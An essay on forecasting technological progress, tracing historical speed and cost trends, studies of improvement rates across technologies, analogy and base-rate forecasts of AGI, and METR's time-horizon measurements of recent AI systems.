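In May 1961 the American rocket engineer and science-fiction writer G. Harry Stine published the article "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative". In an excerpt reprinted as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, he described a curve of the highest speeds people had reached, starting with walking. Each type of vehicle improved quickly and then levelled off near its practical limit, but a new, faster type always took over, so the combined curve kept getting steeper.

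The table shows how much steeper the increase in speed was. The speeds up to 1947 are Stine's, converted to km/h, and the last two rows add speeds from the 1960s.

| From | To | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Runner, 30,000 BC (16 km/h) | Horse, 2000 BC (48 km/h) | 17,700 years |
| Horse, 2000 BC (48 km/h) | Train, 1905 (a claimed 206 km/h) | 1,900 years |
| Train, 1905 (206 km/h) | Aircraft at the speed of sound, 1947 (about 1,060 km/h) | 18 years |
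| Aircraft, 1947 (1,060 km/h) | First person in orbit, 1961 (about 28,000 km/h) | 3 years |
| First person in orbit, 1961 (28,000 km/h) | Apollo 10, 1969 (about 39,900 km/h) | 16 years |

Until 1961 the doubling time was shrinking, so speed was growing faster than exponentially. Stine noticed this because his curve still bent upwards on graph paper that turns exponential growth into a straight line. Unlike an exponential curve, a curve with shrinking doubling times can reach infinity in a finite time. If successive doublings take 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, and so on, infinitely many of them fit into 16 years. Stine concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", and he worried that this was too cautious. He admitted he had no idea how they would do it, but he took the curve as a sign that a major scientific breakthrough was coming.

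The curve had worked well until then. According to Stine, members of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew it in 1953 and used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957, and Sputnik did so that October. Experts who relied on their judgement did worse. Yuri Gagarin went into orbit in April 1961, but soon after Sputnik a planetarium director had predicted a crewed rocket in space by 1968, and Look magazine, which had pooled scientists' opinions, had expected the first crewed satellite between 1970 and 1980.

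But in 1953 engineers were already building large rockets. The curve helped the Air Force guess when, in the next few years, a known type of vehicle would reach a certain speed. Stine's forecast for 1982 depended on a vehicle that nobody had invented and that physics may not allow.

The writer Damien Broderick made both criticisms in *Stine* (1997), a post to a mailing list. He described the curves as lines drawn through four or five quite different histories. Athletes break records all the time, he pointed out, but no runner will ever cover a mile in a tenth of a second. Nothing material can travel faster than light, and getting close takes enormous energy. Broderick calculated that a 100-ton starship travelling at 99.99% of the speed of light would have the energy of more than 220 million megatons of TNT. The standard formula gives about 150 million, which is still impractical. Stine's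 forecasts would have supplied that energy, because another of his curves showed that by 1981 each person would control as much energy as the Sun produces.

Another of Stine's curves was about computers. He put the number of circuits in the human brain at four billion and thought that a computer might have as many by 1970. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. But the number kept growing exponentially, and by the early 2010s a single chip could hold more than four billion. Sullivan (1996), in *Prediction*, calls the speed forecast deeply flawed but credits Stine with foreseeing the growth of computing power. The computing trend continued, although Stine's date was decades too early, whereas the speed trend was about to end. Both curves rose steeply in 1961, and he could not tell from their shape which would last.

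People have continued to plot top speeds over time. *Plateau of Progress*, a post on Kelly's blog The Technium, reproduces a slide by George Whitesides, then head of the spaceflight company Virgin Galactic. The slide shows that top speeds stalled in recent decades and projects that vehicles could reach the speed of light by 2060 if tenfold increases resumed, though Kelly bet against it.

### Why airliners stopped getting faster

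The 707 cruised at about 83% of the speed of sound. Close to the speed of sound, shock waves form on an aircraft and add drag, which lowers its glide ratio. The supersonic Concorde cruised about 2.4 times as fast as a Boeing 747. Its glide ratio at that speed was about 7, compared with about 17 for the 747. The power needed per kilogram is proportional to speed divided by glide ratio, so Concorde needed roughly six times as much.

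Reed's *Nothing Lasts Forever*, a blog post by a specialist in high-performance computing, also lists public reaction to sonic booms and the effect of high temperatures on materials among the reasons airspeeds stopped rising. None of these made supersonic travel impossible. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only fourteen of the aircraft entered airline service.

Passengers also had less and less to gain from speed. Doubling an ocean liner's speed from 35 to 70 km/h would have saved 79 hours on the journey of about 5,500 km from New York to London. Doubling the speed of a 707 would have saved about three hours, and it would not have shortened the trip to the airport. Each doubling of speed saves half as much time as the one before, while the cost tends to rise.

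Reed points out that aviation kept improving in ways other than speed. Later airliners carried more people, flew further and used less fuel, and better electronics made them safer. *A Quantitative Analysis of Possible Futures of Autonomous Transport* (Benson, Sumanth and Colling, 2018) measures how far one inflation-adjusted dollar moves a given weight of cargo. For air cargo, that distance grew by 5.5% a year between 1954 and 2004, doubling about every 13 years. Almost all of that growth came after airliners had stopped getting faster. Aviation's speed therefore followed something like an S-curve, while its improvement on cost looked exponential for another half-century.

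### Why early data give little warning

A plateau is hard to see coming because growth slows only slightly at first. On the standard S-curve, a technology that has reached a tenth of its limit still grows at 90% of its original rate. If it started at 5.6% a year, the rate Smil calculates for speed from 1900 to 1958, it would still be growing at about 5.0%.

Real measurements fluctuate too much for anyone to notice this. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) studied the costs of 53 improving technologies. Its data suggest that if a technology improves by 5.6% a year on average, the change in any single year typically differs from that average by about 6 percentage points. With that much noise, detecting a drop from 5.6% to 5.0% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 500 years of data.

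The end of the rise in airliner speeds was even harder to predict, because speeds rose unusually fast just before they stopped rising. A forecaster in 1958 would have seen progress accelerating. Propeller airliners of the early 1950s cruised at roughly 500 km/h, and within a decade jets had raised this by more than half.

### Plateaus inside computing

Computing is the usual example of exponential progress that lasts. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He predicted that it would grow from about 64 to about 65,000 by 1975, and it did. He then revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, and growth continued at roughly that rate for decades. The fastest supercomputers became about a trillion times faster between 1965 and 2015, doubling in speed about every 15 months.

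Yet one measure of computing, chip clock speed, followed much the same pattern as airliner speed. Clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes per second, rose from about 5 million in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000. It levelled off at about 3.5 billion from 2002 because faster chips produced more heat than manufacturers could affordably remove. If the earlier growth had continued, chips in 2026 would take about 7,000 billion steps per second.

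Total computing power kept growing because manufacturers put several processors on each chip and supercomputer builders connected thousands of chips. Extra processors speed up a task only if it can be split up. If a tenth of a program's running time consists of steps that must happen one after another, extra processors can never make the program more than ten times faster. Many tasks that involve a lot of data are easy to split up.

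Computing kept growing exponentially by changing designs, as transport had done when aircraft took over from trains. Transport eventually ran out of faster vehicles that enough people would pay for, and computing could run into the same limit. Reed warned that his own field could end up building another Concorde by relying on brute force.

### Studies of many technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) collected the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. Costs outside computing also tended to fall exponentially, but more slowly. The paper quotes Bill Gates as saying that exponential improvement is rare and that people have been "spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model", and disagrees only with the first claim.

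Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas for predicting costs by fitting each one to data up to a past date and comparing its predictions with later costs. Two formulas performed almost equally well. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. In Wright's law, named after an engineer who studied aircraft production in the 1930s, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Wright's law did slightly better, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports a similarly small advantage.

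The two laws give nearly the same predictions because production also tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production grows at 30% a year and cost falls at 10% a year, then each doubling of production cuts the cost by about 24%, and either law describes the result. If production growth slows, cost keeps falling at the same rate under Moore's law but falls more slowly under Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of this kind to decide between the laws. A trend from a period of rapidly growing investment may therefore not continue if investment slows.

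Farmer and Lafond gathered a similar set of 66 technologies. They dropped 13, including crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, because the data did not show a statistically significant improvement. The cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 13% a year in their data. Over 150 years the price of coal went up and down by a factor of about three, without any long-term trend. These cases matter for the argument from tools because a rule about how improving technologies behave does not show that a new technology will improve.

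For the other 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond treated progress as a random walk, in which cost falls by a typical percentage each year and then shifts up or down by chance. These shifts accumulate, so forecasts further ahead are less accurate. They made more than 6,000 test forecasts, each using only six years of data to predict costs up to 20 years ahead, and the errors grew about as fast as their model predicted. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few records were long enough to test this.

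Solar panel prices show that extending a past trend can give a useful forecast with a wide margin of error. Prices fell about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013, when they reached $0.82 per watt. If that trend continued, the price in 2030 would be about $0.15, but Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a 95% range of about $0.02 to $1.20. They estimated a 5% chance, approximately, that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

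Farmer and Lafond also found that the technologies that improve fastest progress least steadily. The typical yearly fluctuation was about three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, plus two percentage points. A technology that improves by 50% a year would therefore fluctuate by about 40 points, while one that improves by 5% a year would fluctuate by about 6. If AI is among the fast improvers, its progress is probably harder to forecast than that of most technologies.

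The next table compares rates of improvement from several sources. The figure for piston engines comes from *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017). The doubling times assume steady growth.

| Technology | What improved | Rate per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | Units per dollar | 58% | 1.2 years | Farmer and Lafond |
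| Transistors | Units per dollar | 50% | 1.4 years | Farmer and Lafond |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 10% | 7 years | Farmer and Lafond |
| Piston engines, 1896–1971 | Watts per dollar | 7.1% | 10 years | *Exploring the relationship* |
| Air cargo, 1954–2004 | Weight × distance per dollar | 5.5% | 13 years | Benson and colleagues |
| Indoor lighting, 1881–2014 | Light per watt | 2.6% | 27 years | IEEE Spectrum |
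| Rail freight, 1890–2001 | Weight × distance per dollar | 1.9% | 36 years | Benson and colleagues |
| Trucking, 1947–2001 | Weight × distance per dollar | 0.6% | 116 years | Benson and colleagues |

These rates depend on the measure. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) lists aircraft transport at 12.2% a year, more than twice the figure for air cargo, presumably because it uses other measures or dates. Some of the rates are averages between two dates, like the doubling times for speed, so they do not show that growth was steady. But the gap between the rates for trucks and transistors is far too large for these details to explain. Smil finds that most technologies that supply energy, materials and transport improve by 1.5% to 3% a year, and he blames Moore's law for making people expect much more.

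In the widest survey, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) sorted nearly all US patents granted from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 technologies. They had performance records for only 30 technologies, among which those with patents more central in the citation network tended to improve faster. They used this relationship to estimate rates for the rest. The average estimate was 19% a year, but more than 60% of the technologies had estimates below 12.5%. The 20 fastest all involved software, and the 20 slowest were mostly simple things such as candles, handles and coat hangers.

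The ranking is believable, but the figures for the fastest software deserve caution. Singh and colleagues estimate that network management software improves by 228.8% a year, which would multiply its performance about 150,000 times in a decade. It is hard to think of a measure on which such software improved that much. An earlier study of 28 technologies measured rates from 3% to 65% a year, so the 228.8% estimate extrapolates far beyond the rates researchers could check.

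Singh and colleagues also argue that S-curves mostly describe single products or components, and that a whole technology keeps improving exponentially as new designs replace old ones. The cost of air cargo and the power of computers fit this pattern. The argument is less convincing as a general law, because most of the cost records that Farmer and Lafond used cover less than 25 years, and a short stretch of an S-curve can look exponential.

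### Why information improves faster than transport

The simplest reason computers improved faster than transport is that information has no fixed size. A chip can store the same number using smaller transistors, and if engineers halve the width of its components, four times as many fit into the same area. Smaller components can also switch faster. A truck must still carry sofas as big and heavy as those of 1950. A 747 with perfect engines would be only about three times as efficient as a real one, while computer engineers started with much more room for improvement.

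Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, put this into a formula. They assume that inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, so the stock of ideas grows exponentially and every technology can draw on it. A technology's yearly rate of improvement is then

rate = K × A / d

where K is the growth rate of the stock of ideas. A measures how strongly performance responds when engineers change a feature such as the size of a component. The interaction number d is the number of other components that a change to one component typically affects.

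Suppose that the stock of ideas grows by 12% a year. A technology with A = 3 and d = 1 would then improve by 36% a year, which is close to the rate for computer chips. A technology with A = 1 and d = 6 would improve by 2% a year, close to the rate for rail freight. These values are only illustrative, but they show how the same growth in ideas could produce very different rates of improvement.

Interactions between parts matter because an idea that improves one part may make another worse. A more powerful aircraft engine may be heavier and need a stronger wing, which adds more weight. Basnet and Magee draw on the engineer Daniel Whitney, who argued that designers cannot divide machines that carry power into independent parts as they can with chips. Connected parts have to suit each other to transfer power efficiently, and one part often has to do several jobs to save weight. These machines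 also have side effects, such as waste heat, and dealing with them can take up much of the design work. Chips have such problems too, as the plateau in clock speed shows.

The formula explains the pattern, but Basnet and Magee left independent tests of many of its predictions to later research. Singh and colleagues found little evidence for a rival explanation, that computing improved faster because more people worked on it. Across technologies, the number of patents in a field, a rough measure of research effort, accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the improvement rates they estimated.

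Telecommunications allows something closer to a before-and-after comparison. Benson and colleagues report that sending information by wire improved by about 14% a year, while wireless transmission, which adopted digital technology from computer chips, improved by about 50% a year. Wires and radio differ in other ways too, so digital technology may not explain the whole difference. Still, it suggests that an industry can improve faster when it uses chips for more of its work.

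### Whether AI belongs with computing

AI systems process information, run on chips and consist largely of software that people can copy at almost no cost. A large neural network repeats the same simple operations billions of times, which suits hardware made of many identical components. For these reasons AI belongs with computing, so transistors and hard disks are the best precedents for its rate of progress, and the vehicles in the argument from tools are poor ones. If AI improved only as fast as the cargo transport that Benson and colleagues studied, its performance per dollar would take between 13 and 170 years to double.

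The growth rates for computing describe quantities with a fixed unit, such as the cost of a transistor. A similar measure for AI would be the cost of completing a fixed task, such as translating a page to a given standard. That cost could fall exponentially, but its fall would not show how soon AI will be able to do tasks that it cannot yet do at any price.

AI also depends on industries that move mass and energy. Developers can get more computation by waiting for cheaper chips or by buying more chips, which requires factories, buildings and power stations. A company that spent $1 billion on computation this year and tripled its spending every year would be spending more than the world's yearly economic output in about eleven years. Progress that comes from rising spending must eventually slow, even if chips and algorithms keep improving at the same rate.

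Finally, many tasks that people want AI to do are partly physical. Benson and colleagues estimate that the hardware for self-driving cars improves by 27.9% a year. But for the total cost of running the vehicles, including fuel, maintenance and the vehicle itself, they use an expected rate of only 4.9%. That is still eight times the historical rate for trucking. The distance a dollar can move a load would double in about 14 years instead of 116.

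## How well people forecast by analogy

Grouping AI with computer chips instead of trucks is a forecast by analogy, and it shortens the expected doubling time from more than a century to less than two years. Researchers have tested how often such forecasts come true, though on much smaller questions than the future of AI.

### An experiment with eight conflicts

People who forecast by analogy often stop at the first case that fits. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, working paper 2004, journal article 2007) gives the example of an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine. The US Environmental Protection Agency approved the refinery by comparing Eastport with a single port, Milford Haven in Wales. Two researchers objected that Milford Haven had not operated for long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes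 of crude oil.

Green and Armstrong designed a procedure, called structured analogies, to make people search more widely:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the situation and, if possible, a list of ways it could end.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogous cases as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
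4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one on the list.
5. The administrator derives a forecast by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of the most similar case.

They tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, most of which they took from news reports or experts' accounts. They disguised the conflicts where necessary and discarded answers from experts who recognised them. Some experts followed the procedure, while others simply chose the outcome they expected from a list of three to six. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

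| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Sports players demanding 55% of revenues | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee contesting a downgraded job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Manufacturer deciding on new plants | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| New sales arrangement with a supermarket | 33 | 38 | 50 |
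| Two countries in dispute over a dam | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

Unaided experts did little better than chance. Experts who used structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, and a gain this large would occur by luck about 4% of the time if the procedure made no difference. But most of the gain came from two conflicts, the ones over the players' pay and the dam. Across the other six, unaided experts averaged 31% accuracy and those using structured analogies averaged 36%.

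Experts who thought of only one analogy forecast correctly 38% of the time, compared with 56% for those who thought of two or more. The figure rose to 60% when they also had direct experience of the case they rated most similar, although this is based on only 23 forecasts. An expert who can recall several cases may know more about that kind of conflict, so the extra analogies may not explain the whole improvement. However, specialists with five or more years of experience in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less.

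Using the fixed rule also improved accuracy. In 22 cases, experts' predictions contradicted their own analogies. The experts were right in 25% of these cases, while applying the rule to the same analogies gave the right answer in 45%. Counting every analogy equally reduced overall accuracy from 46% to 40%, which suggests that the similarity ratings were informative.

The argument from tools lacks most of what this procedure requires. Its supporters usually start with one or two famous successes instead of listing cases before considering the outcomes. The cases are also not fully independent, since cars and early aeroplanes both relied on the petrol engine. Nobody rates how similar a car is to a thinking machine, and "machines surpassed legs" is too vague to record as an outcome because it leaves out the measure, the margin and the date.

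Even a version that met these requirements might not forecast AI well. Green and Armstrong tested only conflicts, which end in one of a few recognisable ways. They thought the method might help elsewhere, but the earlier evidence they found was thin. In one study of sales promotions, for example, a related method did no better than an expert buyer.

### Base rates and the choice of class

A forecaster who has many past cases, known as a reference class, can count how often something happened among them to get a base rate. Green and Armstrong retell an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was helping to design a school curriculum in Israel. His colleagues predicted that they would take 18 to 30 months to prepare a proposal. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member of the team to recall similar projects. The colleague said that about 40% of those teams had given up and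 none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The project took eight years.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Davidson applied this approach to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns only how much time researchers are spending on AI, how much computation they are using and whether AGI has arrived. Davidson asked what probability the person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

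One answer uses the mathematician Laplace's rule that, after s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If each year is a trial, the 64 years without AGI up to 2020 give a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance in the next sixteen. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, which Davidson considered absurd for such an ambitious project.

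He therefore replaced the 50% with a lower starting probability, 1/N, and used reference classes to choose N. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + 64), and the chance of success at some point in the next sixteen years is 16/(N + 79). The table gives the results for his four classes.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
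| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3,000 to 1/50 | 0.5% to 12% |
| Technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 9% |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6% |

Davidson considered the first class the most relevant, but its estimates span a more than twentyfold range. He listed eleven achievements of this kind, with a median completion time of 75 years. The list omits projects that failed, so he had to guess how much to allow for them. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he thought them the least like AGI. He described all these arguments as fairly weak and settled on a first-year chance of about 1/300, which gives 4% by 2036.

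The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. Defining trials by growth in researchers' total working time instead of by calendar years raises the central estimate from 4% to 8%, and defining them by growth in computation raises it to 15%, because Davidson expected both to grow quickly. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate work since 5000 BC. Weighting all those years equally cuts the estimate to 0.2%, while weighting them by the pace of technological progress gives about 3%. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

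In a discussion of *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the model, a critic called the model "useless" because AI research has no clear-cut first trial. Someone replied that the assumption of a first trial matters little, since the forecast depends mostly on the starting probability and the reference classes used to set it. This reply defends the calculation, but it also means that the forecast is only as good as those classes.

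A base rate of this kind also does not account for progress in AI. Suppose the person in isolation started with 1/300 and updated the calculation at the end of 2025, after five more years without AGI. The chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 4.2% to 2.9%, even though AI systems had improved greatly in those years. Davidson acknowledged this limitation and offered his figures as a starting point to adjust with other evidence.

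People can also use reference classes to forecast the rate of progress. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gives an example from Kurzweil, who argues that AI must grow exponentially because it belongs in the same category as transistor counts, hard drives and network capacity, which all grew exponentially. The conclusion follows only if the causes that made chips improve also apply to AI.

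### A record of past predictions

Stuart Armstrong (not the J. Scott Armstrong of the conflict experiment) and Sotala also studied past predictions about AI. Their database had 257 predictions from the 1950s onwards, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The most common prediction was that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, and found no evidence for it.

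Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions looked like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the comparison with non-experts mistakenly relied on a spreadsheet column that recorded how people had reached their predictions, not whether they were experts. Kurzweil and Brooks were each counted in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong produced a new breakdown by group.

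| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ considerably, although the data are sparse. AGI researchers may be optimistic because of what they know, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose that work.

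The database is a poor sample of opinion because it consists of public statements, and people who expect AI soon have more reason to make them. AI Impacts describes the 67 AI and computing researchers in a 1970s survey by Donald Michie as "not especially optimistic".

The database also can't show that most of the forecasters were wrong. An edited version, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, contains 65 predictions with a median date of 2030, so about half are for dates that have not yet come. The early predictions that failed are a reason to distrust confidently predicted dates, but they are weak evidence about whether machines can surpass minds.

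### Whether to argue about AI by analogy

People who disagree about AI often argue by analogy. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects several analogies from the debate over AI's dangers. Sceptics compare worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Their opponents reply that a better comparison is planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. The computer scientist Michael Littman compared work on AGI safety to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars.

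Critics of such analogies say that people choose them to support conclusions they already hold. Someone who objects to comparing AI with domesticated animals may accept a comparison with aliens, although nobody has observed an alien. A vivid comparison can also bring in details that nobody has argued for, such as the hostility of aliens in films. These critics prefer arguments about how AI systems work and what people will use them for.

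Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy apply history unevenly. They think scepticism about AI's risks is on "shaky ground" when it relies on the past. Yet they also draw an inference from the past when they argue that many of today's AI systems would have seemed impossible a generation ago, and treat this as a reason to distrust people who call things impossible now.

Other critics object to the opposite habit of rejecting every historical comparison on the grounds that AI is different. If somebody points out that earlier technologies spread slowly, people with this habit reply that a sufficiently intelligent machine would get round whatever slowed those technologies. No past case or present AI system can count as evidence against this claim, because it concerns a future system. The critics think philosophical arguments of this form have a poor record, and they point to the revolutionary factions in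 Russia, which debated the country's future intensely but overlooked much of what mattered for its economic development.

This example doesn't establish how poor the record is, which would take a count of successes and failures. Sometimes a new technology is different. A physicist who argued in 1940 that an atomic bomb would be nothing like earlier explosives would have been right. The complaint also applies to both sides of the argument from tools, because the category-mismatch objection also claims that the new case is different. Either side can answer it by naming a specific difference and explaining how it would change the outcome. Good did this when he argued that machines could design better machines, which is a testable claim.

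Defenders of analogies reply that stating a comparison openly exposes the assumptions behind it. The two versions of the Mars analogy differ on whether anyone is already attempting the journey. For AI the answer is yes, since companies are spending heavily to build more capable systems. An unstated comparison can do more harm. A writer who describes AIs as born into our society and learning from us makes readers think of children, without having to argue that AIs will turn out as children do. An explicit analogy names its reference class, so others can look up the base rate or propose a different class.

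Both sides have a point. Structured analogies would address part of the critics' complaint, because someone who must list several cases and commit to a rule in advance has less freedom to choose a convenient comparison. But the similarity ratings are still judgements, which people can bias towards the answer they want.

### Five machines as a small reference class

The table applies a simplified version of the method to the question of whether AI will outperform people at most mental work. The scores are illustrative and did not come from a panel of experts. The outcomes are brief summaries.

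| Machine | Similarity (0–10) | Did it outperform people or animals? | Time from early attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | Yes on a smooth road, no on sand or stairs | Unknown |
| Aircraft | 2 | Yes in speed and load, unclear in energy efficiency | Decades or centuries, depending on which attempts count |
| Calculator | 4 | Yes, thousands of times faster at arithmetic | About 300 years from mechanical to electronic machines |
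| Chess program | 5 | Yes, it beats the best players | About 45 years |
| Machine translation | 7 | Yes in speed and cost, disputed in quality for the hardest texts | More than 60 years |

The wheel and the aircraft score low because they supply motion and leave the decisions to people. A calculator does mental work, but only by fixed procedures. A chess program has to choose among many possible moves, although the rules define the whole problem. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the sceptical view that computers won at chess through "brute force rather than general cognition", and anyone who agrees would give the chess program a lower score. Translation scores highest because it draws on knowledge of the world and has no complete set of rules.

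Green and Armstrong's rule uses the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast. Here that case is translation, so the forecast is that AI will do most mental work faster and more cheaply than people, while its quality on the hardest tasks remains in dispute. This forecast depends on one debatable judgement about similarity, because raising the similarity score for chess from 5 to 8 would change it to a clear victory for machines.

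The five machines in the set give some support to the claim that machines can surpass minds, because each outperformed people or animals on at least one measure. After five successes in five cases, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 6/7, or 86%, that the next case will also succeed. But that assumes a fair sample, and these machines are famous partly because they worked. Adding echolocation, photosynthesis and the human gait as three failures would reduce the figure to 60%. Even those failures are debatable, since solar panels capture a larger share of the energy in sunlight than leaves do. The calculator, the chess program and machine translation also all benefited from the same electronic computers, so they are not three independent successes.

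The margins in these cases range from a factor of thousands to a disputed lead, so they don't provide a single figure for how far AI might outperform minds. They don't narrow down the date much either. If AI took between 45 and 300 years from 1956, it would surpass people between 2001 and 2256. A case's outcome can also depend on when someone records it. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, so a forecaster that year would have listed it as a failure.

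The table cannot support any claim about the rate of progress, exponential or otherwise, because it contains no measurements between the first attempts and the final result.

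## What direct measurements of AI progress show

Researchers now publish regular measurements of AI progress, so forecasters no longer have to infer its growth rate from cars, aircraft or computer chips. The most widely quoted measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR reports each system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

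### How METR builds a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score every answer. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group works in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.
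2. An AI system attempts every task, six times each.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from a high chance of success on short tasks to a low chance on long ones.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the system's time horizon.

The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Suppose a system has a horizon of two hours and b is 1. It should then succeed at 67% of one-hour tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

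The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person needs for the task, and the AI system usually finishes it several times faster. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, so they take as long as a new hire or a freelancer would. An experienced member of the team might need much less time.

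### The series from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview

The table gives the time horizons of some leading systems. The first five rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| System | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
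| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond reliable measurement |

In January, METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At the slowest of these rates the horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year, and at the fastest about 17-fold. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of about 19 hours in November 2026 at the slowest rate and 93 hours at the fastest. Forecasters who agree that growth is exponential can therefore still differ almost fivefold in the horizon they expect a year ahead.

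These rates depend partly on the choice of tasks. For the January release, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228. With the new collection, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and an early GPT-4's fell by 35%, which made the trend steeper. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

In early March METR corrected a statistical mistake, lowering the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). The January figures in the table predate the correction. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% cut is equivalent to about a month of progress.

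The estimated growth rate is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons themselves are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in those times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, all the horizons are too short by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same.

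METR's estimate of the doubling time could be too long if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. The newest systems would then have longer horizons than METR reports. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

### The ceiling at 16 hours

METR can measure a system only if METR's collection includes tasks that the system usually fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Only five tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR called the collection "nearly saturated", and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

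The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. A true horizon of 5 hours would mean no progress since Claude Opus 4.5, while one of 66 hours would mean more than three and a half doublings in under three months. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy".

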